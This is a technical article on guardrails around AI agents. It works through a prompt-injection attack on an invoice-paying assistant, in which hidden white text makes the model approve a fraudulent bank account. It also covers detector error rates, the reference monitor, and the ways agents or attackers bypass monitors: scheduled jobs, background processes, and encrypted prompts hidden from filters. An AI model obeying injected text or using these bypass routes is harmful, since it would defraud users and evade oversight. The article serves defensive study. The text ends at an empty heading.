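# Defense wrappers around AI decision procedures: input screens, output checks and richer results

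## Decision procedures and wrappers

A defense wrapper is code, or a second model, that a developer places around the part of an AI system that makes a decision. It screens that part's inputs and checks its outputs without changing the part itself. People in the industry usually call either the screen or the check a guardrail. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems built on language models handle safety this way, with separate guard models that check inputs and outputs. The idea comes from the design of shared military computers and is about half a century older than language models.

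### Definitions

A decision procedure is the part of an AI system that takes a situation as input and returns a choice. It may be a language model, an ordinary program, or some mixture of the two. In symbols it is a function

`D : X → R`

where X is the set of possible inputs and R the set of possible results. Many procedures also carry something over from one decision to the next. Each call then takes the current state along with the input, and returns a new state along with the result:

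`D : S × X → R × S`

State here means whatever the agent keeps between decisions: the text in its context, its memory, its permissions, its plans, and the parameters it has learned. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as hybrid software that combines a language model with memory, tools and conventional code. The memory can range from none, to notes that last one session, to a store that persists as long as the agent runs.

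A wrapper adds two functions. The input screen runs before D and returns either a rejection or an input for D, which may be the original or a cleaned, restructured or translated version of it. The output check runs after D and before the choice takes effect. Together they give

`W(x) = check(x, D(screen(x)))`

except that a rejection by the screen skips D altogether and yields a fallback result that the developer chose in advance. W accepts the same inputs as D and returns the same kind of result, so the rest of the program can call W wherever it used to call D. The points at which inputs enter D and results leave it form the boundary. A wrapper can read and change what passes there, and nothing inside D.

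Wrappers can also keep state. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor as a triple (μ₀, mdecide, mnext): an initial state, a function that decides how to respond to each call the agent proposes, and a function that updates the monitor's state after each of the agent's steps. The update function lets a monitor, for instance, withdraw a tool once the agent has read untrusted content, whereas a monitor without state treats every call as if it were the first.

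### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an assistant built on a language model read its accounts mailbox. For each invoice that arrives, the assistant calls a decision procedure, `approve(invoice)`, which uses the language model to compare the invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's earlier correspondence. The procedure returns a boolean (true or false), and the assistant pays the invoice only if the result is true.

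The payment is a tool call, a request by the model to run an outside function. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools, the model returns the name of a tool with its arguments, and the application runs the corresponding code and sends the output back to the model for the next step. The application, not the model, moves the money, so a developer can put a check between the request and its execution.

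In the first example, the invoice is honest. A paper supplier bills €1,840 for an order the company placed and gives the bank account it has always used. `approve` returns true, the assistant requests the payment, and the application sends it.

The hostile invoice has the same logo and amount but a different account number. It also contains a sentence in white type on the white page, where no employee will notice it, stating that the finance department has verified the new bank details and that the invoice needs no further scrutiny. The language model inside `approve` receives that sentence with the rest of the file, `approve` returns true, and the attacker gets €1,840. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents at run time, describes much the same fraud, in which text hidden in a legitimate-looking invoice makes a financial assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's.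 In that example, there are too many invoices for employees to review reliably by hand.

This attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads so that the agent acts for someone other than its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a similar case in which a job applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve it. He says language models have this weakness because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the developer's instructions from the contents of a file. A database engine, by contrast, can keep commands separate from stored values.

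A wrapper around `approve` could consist of an input screen and an output check. The input screen renders each invoice as a page and passes on only the text that a person could see. The output check looks up the supplier's account in a register that the company keeps outside the mailbox, and changes true to false if the account numbers differ. The honest invoice goes through as before, with an added lookup and a little delay. The screen removes the white sentence from the hostile invoice. The model then receives an invoice with an unfamiliar account number and no explanation for it, so `approve` may well return false even without the output check.

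A more careful attacker would drop the white type and print a polite notice of new bank details in black, leaving the screen nothing to strip. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, as distinct from injected instructions, and their examples include attacker-supplied financial values. `approve` may accept the notice and return true, but the output check still finds the mismatch and returns false because it compares two numbers using a register and doesn't depend on the letter's wording.

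The procedure also returns false for an honest supplier who has changed banks. The assistant cannot tell this refusal from one caused by fraud or a missing purchase order. A later section covers what a richer result would add.

### Why people wrap a procedure

They often have no choice but to put the defense outside the model. The company in the example probably rents its model from a vendor and cannot access its internals, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* concedes that external guards are the best option with black-box access. The paper also argues that this arrangement has a major drawback, because an external guard cannot observe the internal activity in which an injected instruction takes effect.

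Updating a wrapper can also be faster than retraining a model. Adding a supplier to a register takes a minute, while retraining takes data, computing time and a fresh round of tests, because a change made for one behavior can shift others. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes moderation models such as Meta's Llama Guard as "wrapper-level filters" and says they are modular and easy to update, but limited by the fixed categories and finite labeled data they rely on.

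A separate layer also lets a developer test and replace one part at a time. Testing the rule about the supplier register requires a list of account numbers but no language model. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal, goes further and divides the layer itself. One component works out what a command does and another holds the policy on what the agent may do, so its developers can improve the first without changing the second.

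One layer can also serve many models. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) provides a checking layer for any agent that reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The layer requires no retraining, and Yang argues that an external verifier catches mistakes that a trained model still makes. If the company switches vendors, it can keep the register and the check.

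### Retraining, prompting and redesign

Retraining changes D. Adding instructions to a prompt changes D's input, and the instructions work only if D follows them. Redesigning the agent changes which tools D can call, which data it reads, and which steps require a person's approval. Products often combine these remedies with wrappers, and *A2AS* proposes such a mixture for the invoice fraud. Restricting the assistant to read-only operation is a redesign, since the assistant can no longer schedule payments. An input screen can enclose the invoice in tags that mark it as external data. Guiding the model to treat that content as untrusted is prompting. A policy that requires human confirmation for bank accounts is an output check if code holds the payment until someone confirms, but it is just another instruction if it appears only in the prompt.

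Code that compares two account numbers gives the same answer whatever else the invoice contains. A model told to be careful usually is, but an attacker can keep rewording the invoice until it isn't. David C argues that detecting injections, training models to rank instructions above data, and highlighting which text is data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He grants that marking data makes attacks harder, but he puts more weight on safeguards that use no language model and limit what the system can do. He also quotes with approval a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. Under that rule, an assistant reading a stranger's invoice could not pay anyone. An output check written as ordinary code fits his advice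 fairly well, but he warns against relying on an input screen that looks for suspicious phrases.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a panel reported on how to keep a malicious user from reading or altering what he should not. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. Every time a program refers to data, to a device or to another program, a mechanism compares the reference with a list of what that user may do, and refuses anything not on the list. Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

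- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works.

He then applied them to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write files, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify,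 and several teams had already broken into it.

Schneider, in *Science of Security*, summarizes the concept as a monitor that gets control on every event relevant to the policy, blocks execution when the event would violate the policy, and is protected against subversion. He also proved a theorem about which policies such a mechanism can enforce, which a later section discusses. A wrapper around a payment assistant is the same kind of mechanism, and some designers explicitly trace their wrappers to this concept. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a proxy between a language model and its tools and claims all three of Anderson's properties for it. The proxy runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, it applies four layers of deterministic rules that people can test in isolation, and every tool request passes through it, provided that the model has no other route to the tools,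 as the paper assumes.

Many wrappers in use would fail at least one requirement. In October 2025, OpenAI's documentation for its Guardrails library described how, by default, a guardrail that fails to execute, for instance because of a wrong model name, counts as not triggered and the run continues. Developers have to turn on a strict mode to get an error instead. AgentTrust, by contrast, sends the action to review by default after an internal failure. The verification requirement is even harder to meet. *Tether* notes that many production agents use a second language model to review commands before execution, and no one can analyze a language model completely in Anderson's sense. *Tether* and *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorizing tool calls, address this by writing the core of the monitor in Lean, a language that supports machine-checked proofs about programs written in it, though *Agenra*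 still depends on the compiler and the runtime being correct.

Anderson thought a system had little chance of becoming secure by retrofit, and adding a wrapper to a finished product is a retrofit. He was writing about patches to operating systems, where hostile programs ran on the same machine as the controls meant to contain them. A wrapper can do better if it runs elsewhere and is the only component that holds the bank credentials. But that requires redesigning the agent, and a developer who skips that step has built the kind of add-on Anderson warned about.

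### What a wrapper assumes

Using a wrapper assumes that everything important passes through it, that bad cases can be recognized there, and that handling each call on its own is enough. The supplier register in the example depends on all three assumptions.

Whether everything crosses the boundary depends on how the agent can act. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) count 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and compare eight arrangements for controlling them. These range from no control, through gateways on the traffic between agent and tools, to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. By their analysis, five of the paths bypass every arrangement short of kernel enforcement. These five include a job that the agent hands to the system's scheduler and a background process that outlives the call that started it. Their test runs exercised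 only four of the 15 paths, so much of the comparison rests on reasoning about designs. In the invoice case, if the assistant can also run shell commands and reach the bank's credentials, it can schedule a transfer for midnight without any call to `approve`.

Guardrails in ordinary products can also leave gaps. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. If a company splits its assistant into one agent that reads mail and a second that makes payments, the second has no input guardrail. The guide tells developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. *Kairos* (2026) instead places its monitor where data enters and leaves an isolated machine. Its rationale is that a monitor at the tool layer covers only the actions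 that an agent declares.

Whether a wrapper can recognize bad cases at the boundary is partly a mathematical question. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can emit any text of finite length. It shows that a program can block every forbidden text and no permitted one exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. The result does not measure how often real guards err, and it still allows exact enforcement of particular rules, such as "pay only accounts in the register". The company uses that rule as a stand-in for its actual goal, which is to avoid paying frauds. *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that was left out of it, and that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. Likewise, an attacker who first gets a false entry into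 the supplier register will pass the output check every time.

The assumption about single calls is the easiest to overlook, because a blocked payment looks like a success. Yang observes that most production guardrails judge one call at a time, so an agent could read a file of credentials, encode it and send it out in steps that are each harmless on their own. *Kairos* adds that a monitor must tell the agent when it has refused an action, or the agent will carry on as though the action had happened. In the invoice case, the output check has returned false and blocked the payment, but the hostile email is still in the mailbox, the assistant may have saved the new bank details to its memory, and it still has permission to pay when it opens the next message.

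## Screening what goes in

The hostile invoice, with its new account number and sentence in white type, reaches the input screen before `approve`. The screen can reject the invoice, delete the suspicious sentence, extract a few fields and discard the rest, or rewrite the text. Whichever the company chooses, the screen will sometimes do the same to legitimate invoices, which make up nearly all of the mailbox.

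### Rejecting the whole input

A screen that rejects needs a detector, usually a small classifier that scores how closely a text resembles an attack. The screen extracts all the text in the file, including the white sentence, and passes it to the detector. If the score exceeds the developer's threshold, the wrapper returns its fallback result, which in this case would be false. Otherwise the invoice goes through unchanged, with the white sentence still in it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes detectors as the easiest defense to deploy, since neither the agent nor its model has to change.

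When the detector wrongly flags an honest invoice, the supplier goes unpaid or waits for an employee to review it. Such mistakes can be hard to predict. In one of Liu's tests, a simulated banking tool changed a user's password and returned the message "Password updated." PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, gave that message a score of 1.00, the highest possible. An agent behind such a screen would fail a task even though nobody had attacked it.

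### Removing the suspicious part

A screen can instead delete the white sentence and pass on the rest. The difficulty is deciding what to delete. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that injected prompts are imperative sentences, which software can find easily, but that honest text is full of imperatives too. One of their examples is an email titled "TODOs for the week", most of which would be lost if the screen deleted every imperative. They therefore trained a small language model on inputs paired with correctly cleaned versions. The model receives the user's instruction along with the untrusted data, so it can keep the imperatives that matter to the task. Across several benchmarks, the filter cut the share of successful attacks from over 40% to about 2%, and the agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 1%. The tests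 covered only hand-written styles of attack.

Suppose an honest supplier writes "Do not pay until we have replaced the damaged boxes." If the filter mistakes that for an injected instruction and deletes it, `approve` never receives it and the company pays for damaged goods. Someone could notice a rejected invoice, but a deletion may go unnoticed. Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, compares such filters to early web forums that blocked malicious scripts by stripping out anything resembling an HTML tag, which left users unable to discuss HTML. The framework in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) needlessly scrutinized or filtered 5.7% of honest retrieved texts. Most of these contained instruction-like language, such as technical documentation describing system commands.

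### Parsing into a fixed structure

The third operation leaves no free text to filter. The developer lists the fields that `approve` needs and gives each a type and a permitted range. A parser fills in the fields and a validator checks them: the supplier must be on the company's list, the amount must be a positive number with two decimals, the account number must have the right length and check digits. If a field fails, the screen rejects the invoice. If they all pass, `approve` receives something like this:

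`{supplier: 4417, order: 20931, amount: 1840.00, currency: EUR, account: ...}`

The parser drops the sentence in white text because it fits none of the fields. It would drop a polite notice of new bank details printed in black for the same reason.

An older argument for doing this comes from language-theoretic security, which treats the valid inputs to a program as a formal language. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue that a program cannot be correct unless it recognizes its input correctly. They observe that developers tend to scatter hand-written checks through their code, so later parts of a program rely on properties that no earlier check has established. A crafted input can then put the program into states its designers never planned. The remedy is to write a grammar for the valid inputs and use a parser that accepts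 exactly what the grammar allows, so that the program works only on input it has fully recognized.

For this to work, the grammar has to be simple. Formal languages range from patterns that a machine with a small fixed memory can recognize to undecidable languages, for which no algorithm can always tell valid strings from invalid ones. Sassaman and colleagues argue that if a file format is undecidable, testing cannot reveal all the ways its checks can fail. They therefore advise designers to choose the simplest input language that does the job and the weakest parser that can handle it. They class PDF as undecidable, partly because a PDF can embed JavaScript. This is a problem for a company that receives its invoices as PDFs.

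Their account of database injection carries over well to language models. A malicious query is valid for the database in isolation but invalid for the database's role in the larger application. Similarly, a sentence about verified bank details is valid input for a language model, which accepts any text, but the company has no use for it in deciding whether to pay. No grammar of English separates the two uses, but a grammar of five fields does because it has no field for the sentence.

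If the supplier sends structured data, ordinary code can fill in the fields. Otherwise a language model usually has to extract them from the supplier's letter, and an attacker may manipulate that model. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes a way to limit the damage if this happens. One model derives a structured language from examples of harmless conversations. Another converts messages into that language, and an ordinary program then verifies every field. A manipulated converter can still choose a wrong value, but it cannot add a new kind of instruction or put text into a numeric field.

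Other designs apply the same restriction between two models. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and a privileged agent selects the actions. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only values of approved types, such as booleans and floating-point numbers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the quarantined model stores its findings in named variables. The privileged model can then request a payment to `$ACCOUNT`, for example, without reading the variable's contents.

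None of these designs guarantees that the values are true. An attacker can supply a well-formed account number, which is a case of the malicious data injection that Kim and colleagues describe. A boolean can also be wrong. A quarantined model that reads the white sentence may well set a field called `bank_details_verified` to true. Developers do better to limit the fields to facts the company can check elsewhere.

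Anything an honest supplier writes that doesn't fit a field is lost. If a supplier notes that half the order will arrive next month and asks for only €920 for now, the note disappears and `approve` compares the full amount with the purchase order. *Twin Agent* (2026) identifies a related drawback of strict separation between agents. If the privileged agent makes its plan before the untrusted material has been read, the plan cannot use what that material reveals, unless the system allows replanning or some restricted feedback. An assistant that has planned only to pay or refuse cannot then decide to ask the supplier a question. The company can add fields for partial deliveries and disputed items, but each new field enlarges the language that the screen has to recognize.

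### Paraphrasing and normalizing

The screen can paraphrase the invoice by having another model restate its text, then pass the restatement to `approve`. This can disrupt attacks that depend on an exact sequence of characters. It does much less against the white sentence, which works through its meaning, because a faithful paraphrase will still include the claim that the finance department has verified the new account. The paraphrasing model also reads the hostile text and could obey it. A wrapper tested on threats, examined in a later section, goes further and translates the input into an equivalent one.

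Normalizing uses ordinary code to convert dates and numbers to one format, replace look-alike letters, strip invisible characters, and render the page so that only visible text remains. Sassaman and colleagues consider the normalization of complex network protocols a close relative of strict parsing because it removes ambiguity. They are concerned with components that interpret the same message differently. The white sentence creates this kind of difference, because an employee looking at the page doesn't see it but a model receiving the file's text does.

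Paraphrasing can make an honest supplier's message less precise. A paraphrase may turn "thirty days from delivery" into "within a month", and one changed digit in an account number sends the money to a stranger, so a careful developer would copy the numbers from the original and paraphrase only the prose. Altering inputs can also reduce accuracy in image recognition. DiffPure, a defense for image classifiers, adds noise to each incoming picture and uses a generative model to remove it, along with any changes an attacker has made. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that DiffPure lowered accuracy on untouched pictures of faces from 99.43% to 94%. On a harder set of photographs, the defended classifier got 74% of the untouched pictures right and 43% of the attacked ones.

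### Rare attacks and false alarms

Rejection and removal both depend on telling hostile text from honest text, which is harder than a detector's accuracy suggests because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are hostile, and the detector catches 95% of the hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so 0.94% of its alarms are real.

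In general, if p is the share of hostile inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

`P(hostile | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)`

Raising the detection rate d to 100% would bring the share of alarms that are real attacks only to 0.99%, while lowering the false alarm rate f to 0.01% instead would bring it to just under half. When attacks are this rare, a developer should care much more about false alarms than about the last few percentage points of detection.

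If each hostile invoice would cost the company €1,840 and nothing else would stop the payment, the 95 true alarms save €174,800, or about €17.50 for each of the 9,999 false alarms. Rejecting flagged invoices is worthwhile only if wrongly refusing an honest supplier's invoice costs the company less than that in staff time and goodwill. The screen saves less with the supplier register in place, because the output check would have blocked many of the same payments.

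A flagged input is still far more likely to be hostile than an ordinary one, with a chance of about 1 in 106 compared with 1 in 10,000. Among the inputs that pass, the chance falls to about 1 in 198,000. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which inputs deserve a slower second check. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 hostile and 100 honest inputs would remain flagged. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because two detectors with similar training data are likely to misclassify the same texts.

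### Measured detection and false alarms

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text an agent's tools return. He replayed the correct tool calls from two benchmarks, AgentDojo (office, travel, banking and chat tasks) and τ-bench (customer service for a retailer and an airline), without any language model, so he knew the outputs contained no attack. He then inserted attacks, repeated the calls, and labeled an output hostile if it differed from the clean version. For comparison he used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code. Because clean outputs greatly outnumber hostile ones in practice, he reports detection rates at the threshold where each detector flags 1% of clean inputs. The table gives his results for five detectors.

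| Detector | False alarms on AgentDojo, default threshold | Honest AgentDojo tasks blocked | Detection at 1% false alarms: AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
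| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The share of blocked tasks is higher than the share of flagged outputs because a task involves several outputs and one false alarm stops it. A company that chose PIGuard for its 95.1% score on BIPIA would either block more than half of the legitimate work on AgentDojo's tasks or let nearly every attack through.

Liu traces the difference to training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that he used on τ-bench, but as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected those 53 no better than the nine it had never seen (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs shared no training data with any of the benchmarks, but its developers trained it on inputs structured like an agent's. Liu also gave two general language models the user's request and asked them whether each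 tool output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something else. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. All these figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Liu set the 1% threshold on the same benign data he used for the test. Attackers who adapt to a particular filter also succeed more often than fixed test sets like these suggest.

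Training on better examples of honest text can greatly reduce false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the standard test, a text's length and its position in the conversation were almost enough to separate hostile cases from honest ones. They therefore added matched harmless examples to the training data, including ordinary text in the format of an injection. The same data also improved a filter that reads only text, as a wrapper must, since it has no access to the model's internal activity. On six open models, the probes' false-alarm rate on conversations without an injection fell from 41–80% to 4–27%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Even a 4% false-alarm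 rate, the low end of the new range, would produce about 40,000 false alarms in the million-input example.

A scope filter asks a different question, namely whether a request belongs to the agent's job at all. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe one that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents. They compared four architectures for it. An embedding filter turns each request into a vector and compares it with stored examples of allowed and forbidden requests. A fine-tuned classifier learns the distinction from examples for each agent. A language-model classifier receives a written description of the agent's scope along with the request. A hybrid settles the clear cases by embedding and sends the rest to a language model. For this comparison the paper gives ratings without error rates:

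| Architecture | Classification | Transfer to other agents | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hybrid | High | High | High |
| Language-model classifier | High | High | Low |

The embedding filter was the fastest, but it handles unfamiliar requests poorly, and someone has to maintain a database of examples for every agent. The fine-tuned classifier lost accuracy on agents outside its training data. Uber chose the language-model classifier, mostly because one model can serve many agents if each supplies its own description.

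Pal and colleagues measured error rates for different ways of describing an agent to the classifier that screens its messages. Their benchmark has 2,180 messages, which are requests to four kinds of agent and the agents' replies. With only a general description of the agent, the classifier caught 92.6% of attacks but 57.3% of harmless requests outside the agent's scope, and it wrongly blocked 3.7% of legitimate messages. A list of permitted intents, revised once after a review of the errors, raised the two detection rates to 97.0% and 93.5%, while false blocks stayed almost the same, at 3.6%. A list of forbidden intents alone caught 87.2% of attacks and only 14.5% of out-of-scope requests, and wrongly blocked 8.7% of legitimate messages. This supports the advice from language-theoretic security to define what is valid, since nobody can list everything that is invalid.

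Uber's choice of model reflects the need to avoid false alarms. In a test on one of its agents, the model that Uber deployed approved 99–100% of legitimate requests but let through 15% of a general set of attacks. A smaller model let through 11% of those attacks but approved as few as 49% of the legitimate requests. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the system wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of the others. It also rejects, without classifying them, the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit.

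Only part of this evidence applies to the company with the invoices. The threat in Uber's case is a malicious customer typing to the agent, and Pal and colleagues did not test instructions hidden in documents. Their closest experiment used messages that added something forbidden to a legitimate request, and the filter blocked 92.2% of them. Blocking such a message would stop the hostile invoice, but an honest supplier who added an unrelated request to a real bill would probably go unpaid too.

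### Detection and classification

Some of these errors come from poor training data, which developers can fix. Two theoretical results suggest that others will be harder to remove. One concerns adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that detecting these inputs and classifying them correctly are nearly equivalent tasks if computing time is ignored. Many researchers had hoped that detection would be easier.

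He takes a detector to be a classifier that can also answer ⊥, meaning "rejected", a form of the abstention that a later section covers. The detector is robust at distance ε on an honest input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or answers ⊥. From any such detector Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

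1. Run the detector on the possibly altered input x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it returns ⊥, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one, x′, that the detector accepts, and use the label of x′.

If x̂ lies within ε/2 of the honest x, the search must succeed, because x itself qualifies. Any x′ it finds lies within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x. At that distance the detector either labels an input correctly or rejects it. It did not reject x′, so its label is correct. A similar construction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε, though that detector may reject some honest inputs.

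The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and it ignores the computation needed for the search, which is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr still considers the construction a useful plausibility test because it requires no extra training data, and data rather than computing power seems to limit how robust classifiers are. He applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. For example, one detector's claimed 75% accuracy against alterations of size 2.9 on small photographs implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, while the best real classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. Stronger attacks later broke many such detectors.

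Tramèr has not shown that robust detection is impossible. A detector may still handle changes twice as large as a classifier can, and it may run quickly where the classifier built from it would not. The theorem also transfers poorly to invoices. It assumes that the right answer stays the same within a small distance of the original input. Distance between texts can be measured, for example by counting changed characters, but changing a few digits of an account number can turn an honest invoice into a fraudulent one. An attacker who hides a sentence in white text also has no reason to keep the change small. For text, the result is better read as a warning against assuming that screening is easier than the decision `approve` makes.

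### The cost of filtering prompts

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof relies on hiding a message in the randomness of ordinary text. A program that generates text makes a series of random choices, and someone with the same program can work backward from the text to those choices. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that it looks like random bits, then uses those bits to make the program's choices. The resulting prompt looks like any innocent prompt, but a specially constructed model can recover the bits, decrypt the request and carry it out.

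To keep the filter from doing the same, the attacker locks the key in a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a set amount of computation to solve. The puzzle here is to compute

`r^(2^t) mod n`

where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who does not know the primes needs about t squarings, one after another, and extra processors do not help. The attacker chose the primes and has a shortcut. If t is within the model's reach but far beyond the filter's, the model can read the message and the filter cannot even tell that there is one.

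The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to carry a hidden message, and that the filter accepts nearly all innocent prompts. The filter may query the model during training but lacks full access to the model's weights and architecture when in use. Ball and colleagues extend the result to screens that rewrite prompts. These screens also fail if a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) would survive their edits, so lightly paraphrasing prompts is not enough.

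They concede that the model in the proof may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked like a theoretical edge case until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a fair reason not to promise that a low-compute external filter will work for every model. But it is little evidence of how often a filter fails on the model the company rents, since nobody has shown that this model contains such a decoder.

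The main theorem does not rule out a filter that works well with ordinary models, and it does not cover one that uses as much compute as the model or can inspect its internals. Ball and colleagues doubt the value of a filter that uses that much compute, because a filter as capable as the model raises the question of who checks the filter. The argument also does not seem to apply to parsing, because the hidden message needs varied text that reaches the model more or less intact, and a supplier number, an order number and an amount leave little room for one.

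### Raising the attacker's cost

Despite these problems, a defender may still want a screen, because even one that sometimes fails can make attacks require more effort. The FAR.AI post describes this effect for image classifiers, where defenses give only partial protection but attackers now need more sophisticated methods or larger alterations. In the mailbox, if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, and the failed attempts trigger alarms that an employee can follow up.

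How much an input screen helps depends on how easily an attacker can try again. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, so the attempts are hardly independent. For these reasons, Willison argues that a defense that works 99% of the time is no good against an adversary, who will look for the remaining 1%. He makes exceptions for applications where a 95% defense is enough and for those that can work with a controlled subset of language. He sees little harm in private chat, where a malicious user only gets a strange answer, but an attack that triggers a payment is more serious.

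The argument based on the effort a screen demands is stronger when the screen is combined with a different kind of check. Rendering the page adds almost no work for honest suppliers, but it forces an attacker to put any explanation of the new account where an employee can see it, and the attacker must still get past the supplier register.

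## Checking what comes out

When nothing in a forged invoice is wrong except the account number, a screen that looks for attacks has nothing to flag. But if `approve` returns true, the assistant still has to request a payment:

`pay(supplier: 4417, account: ..., amount: 1840.00)`

The output check looks up the account number from the payment request in the register. A parser at the input could do the same lookup, but only for account numbers that arrive on an invoice. Because the output check examines the proposed payment itself, it can stop the payment whether the wrong account number came from a forged letter, a false entry in the assistant's memory or a digit that the model copied wrongly. If the model requests the same payment twice for one honest invoice, there is no fault in the input to detect, so only an output check can help.

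### Kinds of output check

The simplest output check is a classifier that reads a finished answer and releases or withholds it. It can judge the whole text, but the user sees nothing until both the model and the classifier have finished, and the developer pays for a second model to read everything the first one writes. The classifier tends to miss disguised harmful answers, and its false alarms tend to be harmless texts about sensitive subjects.

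Chat products usually display words as the model produces them, so they need a classifier that works on unfinished text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one to estimate, after each token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The wrapper stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. This adds little delay, but the classifier decides on partial evidence and the user keeps any text already displayed. In one test, a software bug released up to 128 further tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a successful attack on the classifier.

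Training such a classifier is awkward because the labels describe whole texts. Two answers may share a harmless opening, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the estimate for the opening toward 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. For a later system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave each position t in the text a weight in training:

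`w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)`

Here z_t is the classifier's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ sets how strongly the weights favor high scores. The sum runs over all positions s. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the classifier can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which is appropriate because a single one ends the answer.

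None of this matters for a payment, because an incomplete tool call does nothing. The application can wait for the complete arguments and check them with fixed rules, which are ordinary code that reads the tool's name and the values the model supplied. Rules take milliseconds and cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and maintain them, and they miss whatever their author did not foresee.

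A developer can also ask a second model to judge each proposed action. This model can assess actions that no rule describes, but every action needs another model call, which often takes a second or more, and the judge tends to block legitimate actions that look unusual. Monitoring of this kind also gets expensive at scale. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment and describes the computing cost as significant.

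### AgentTrust

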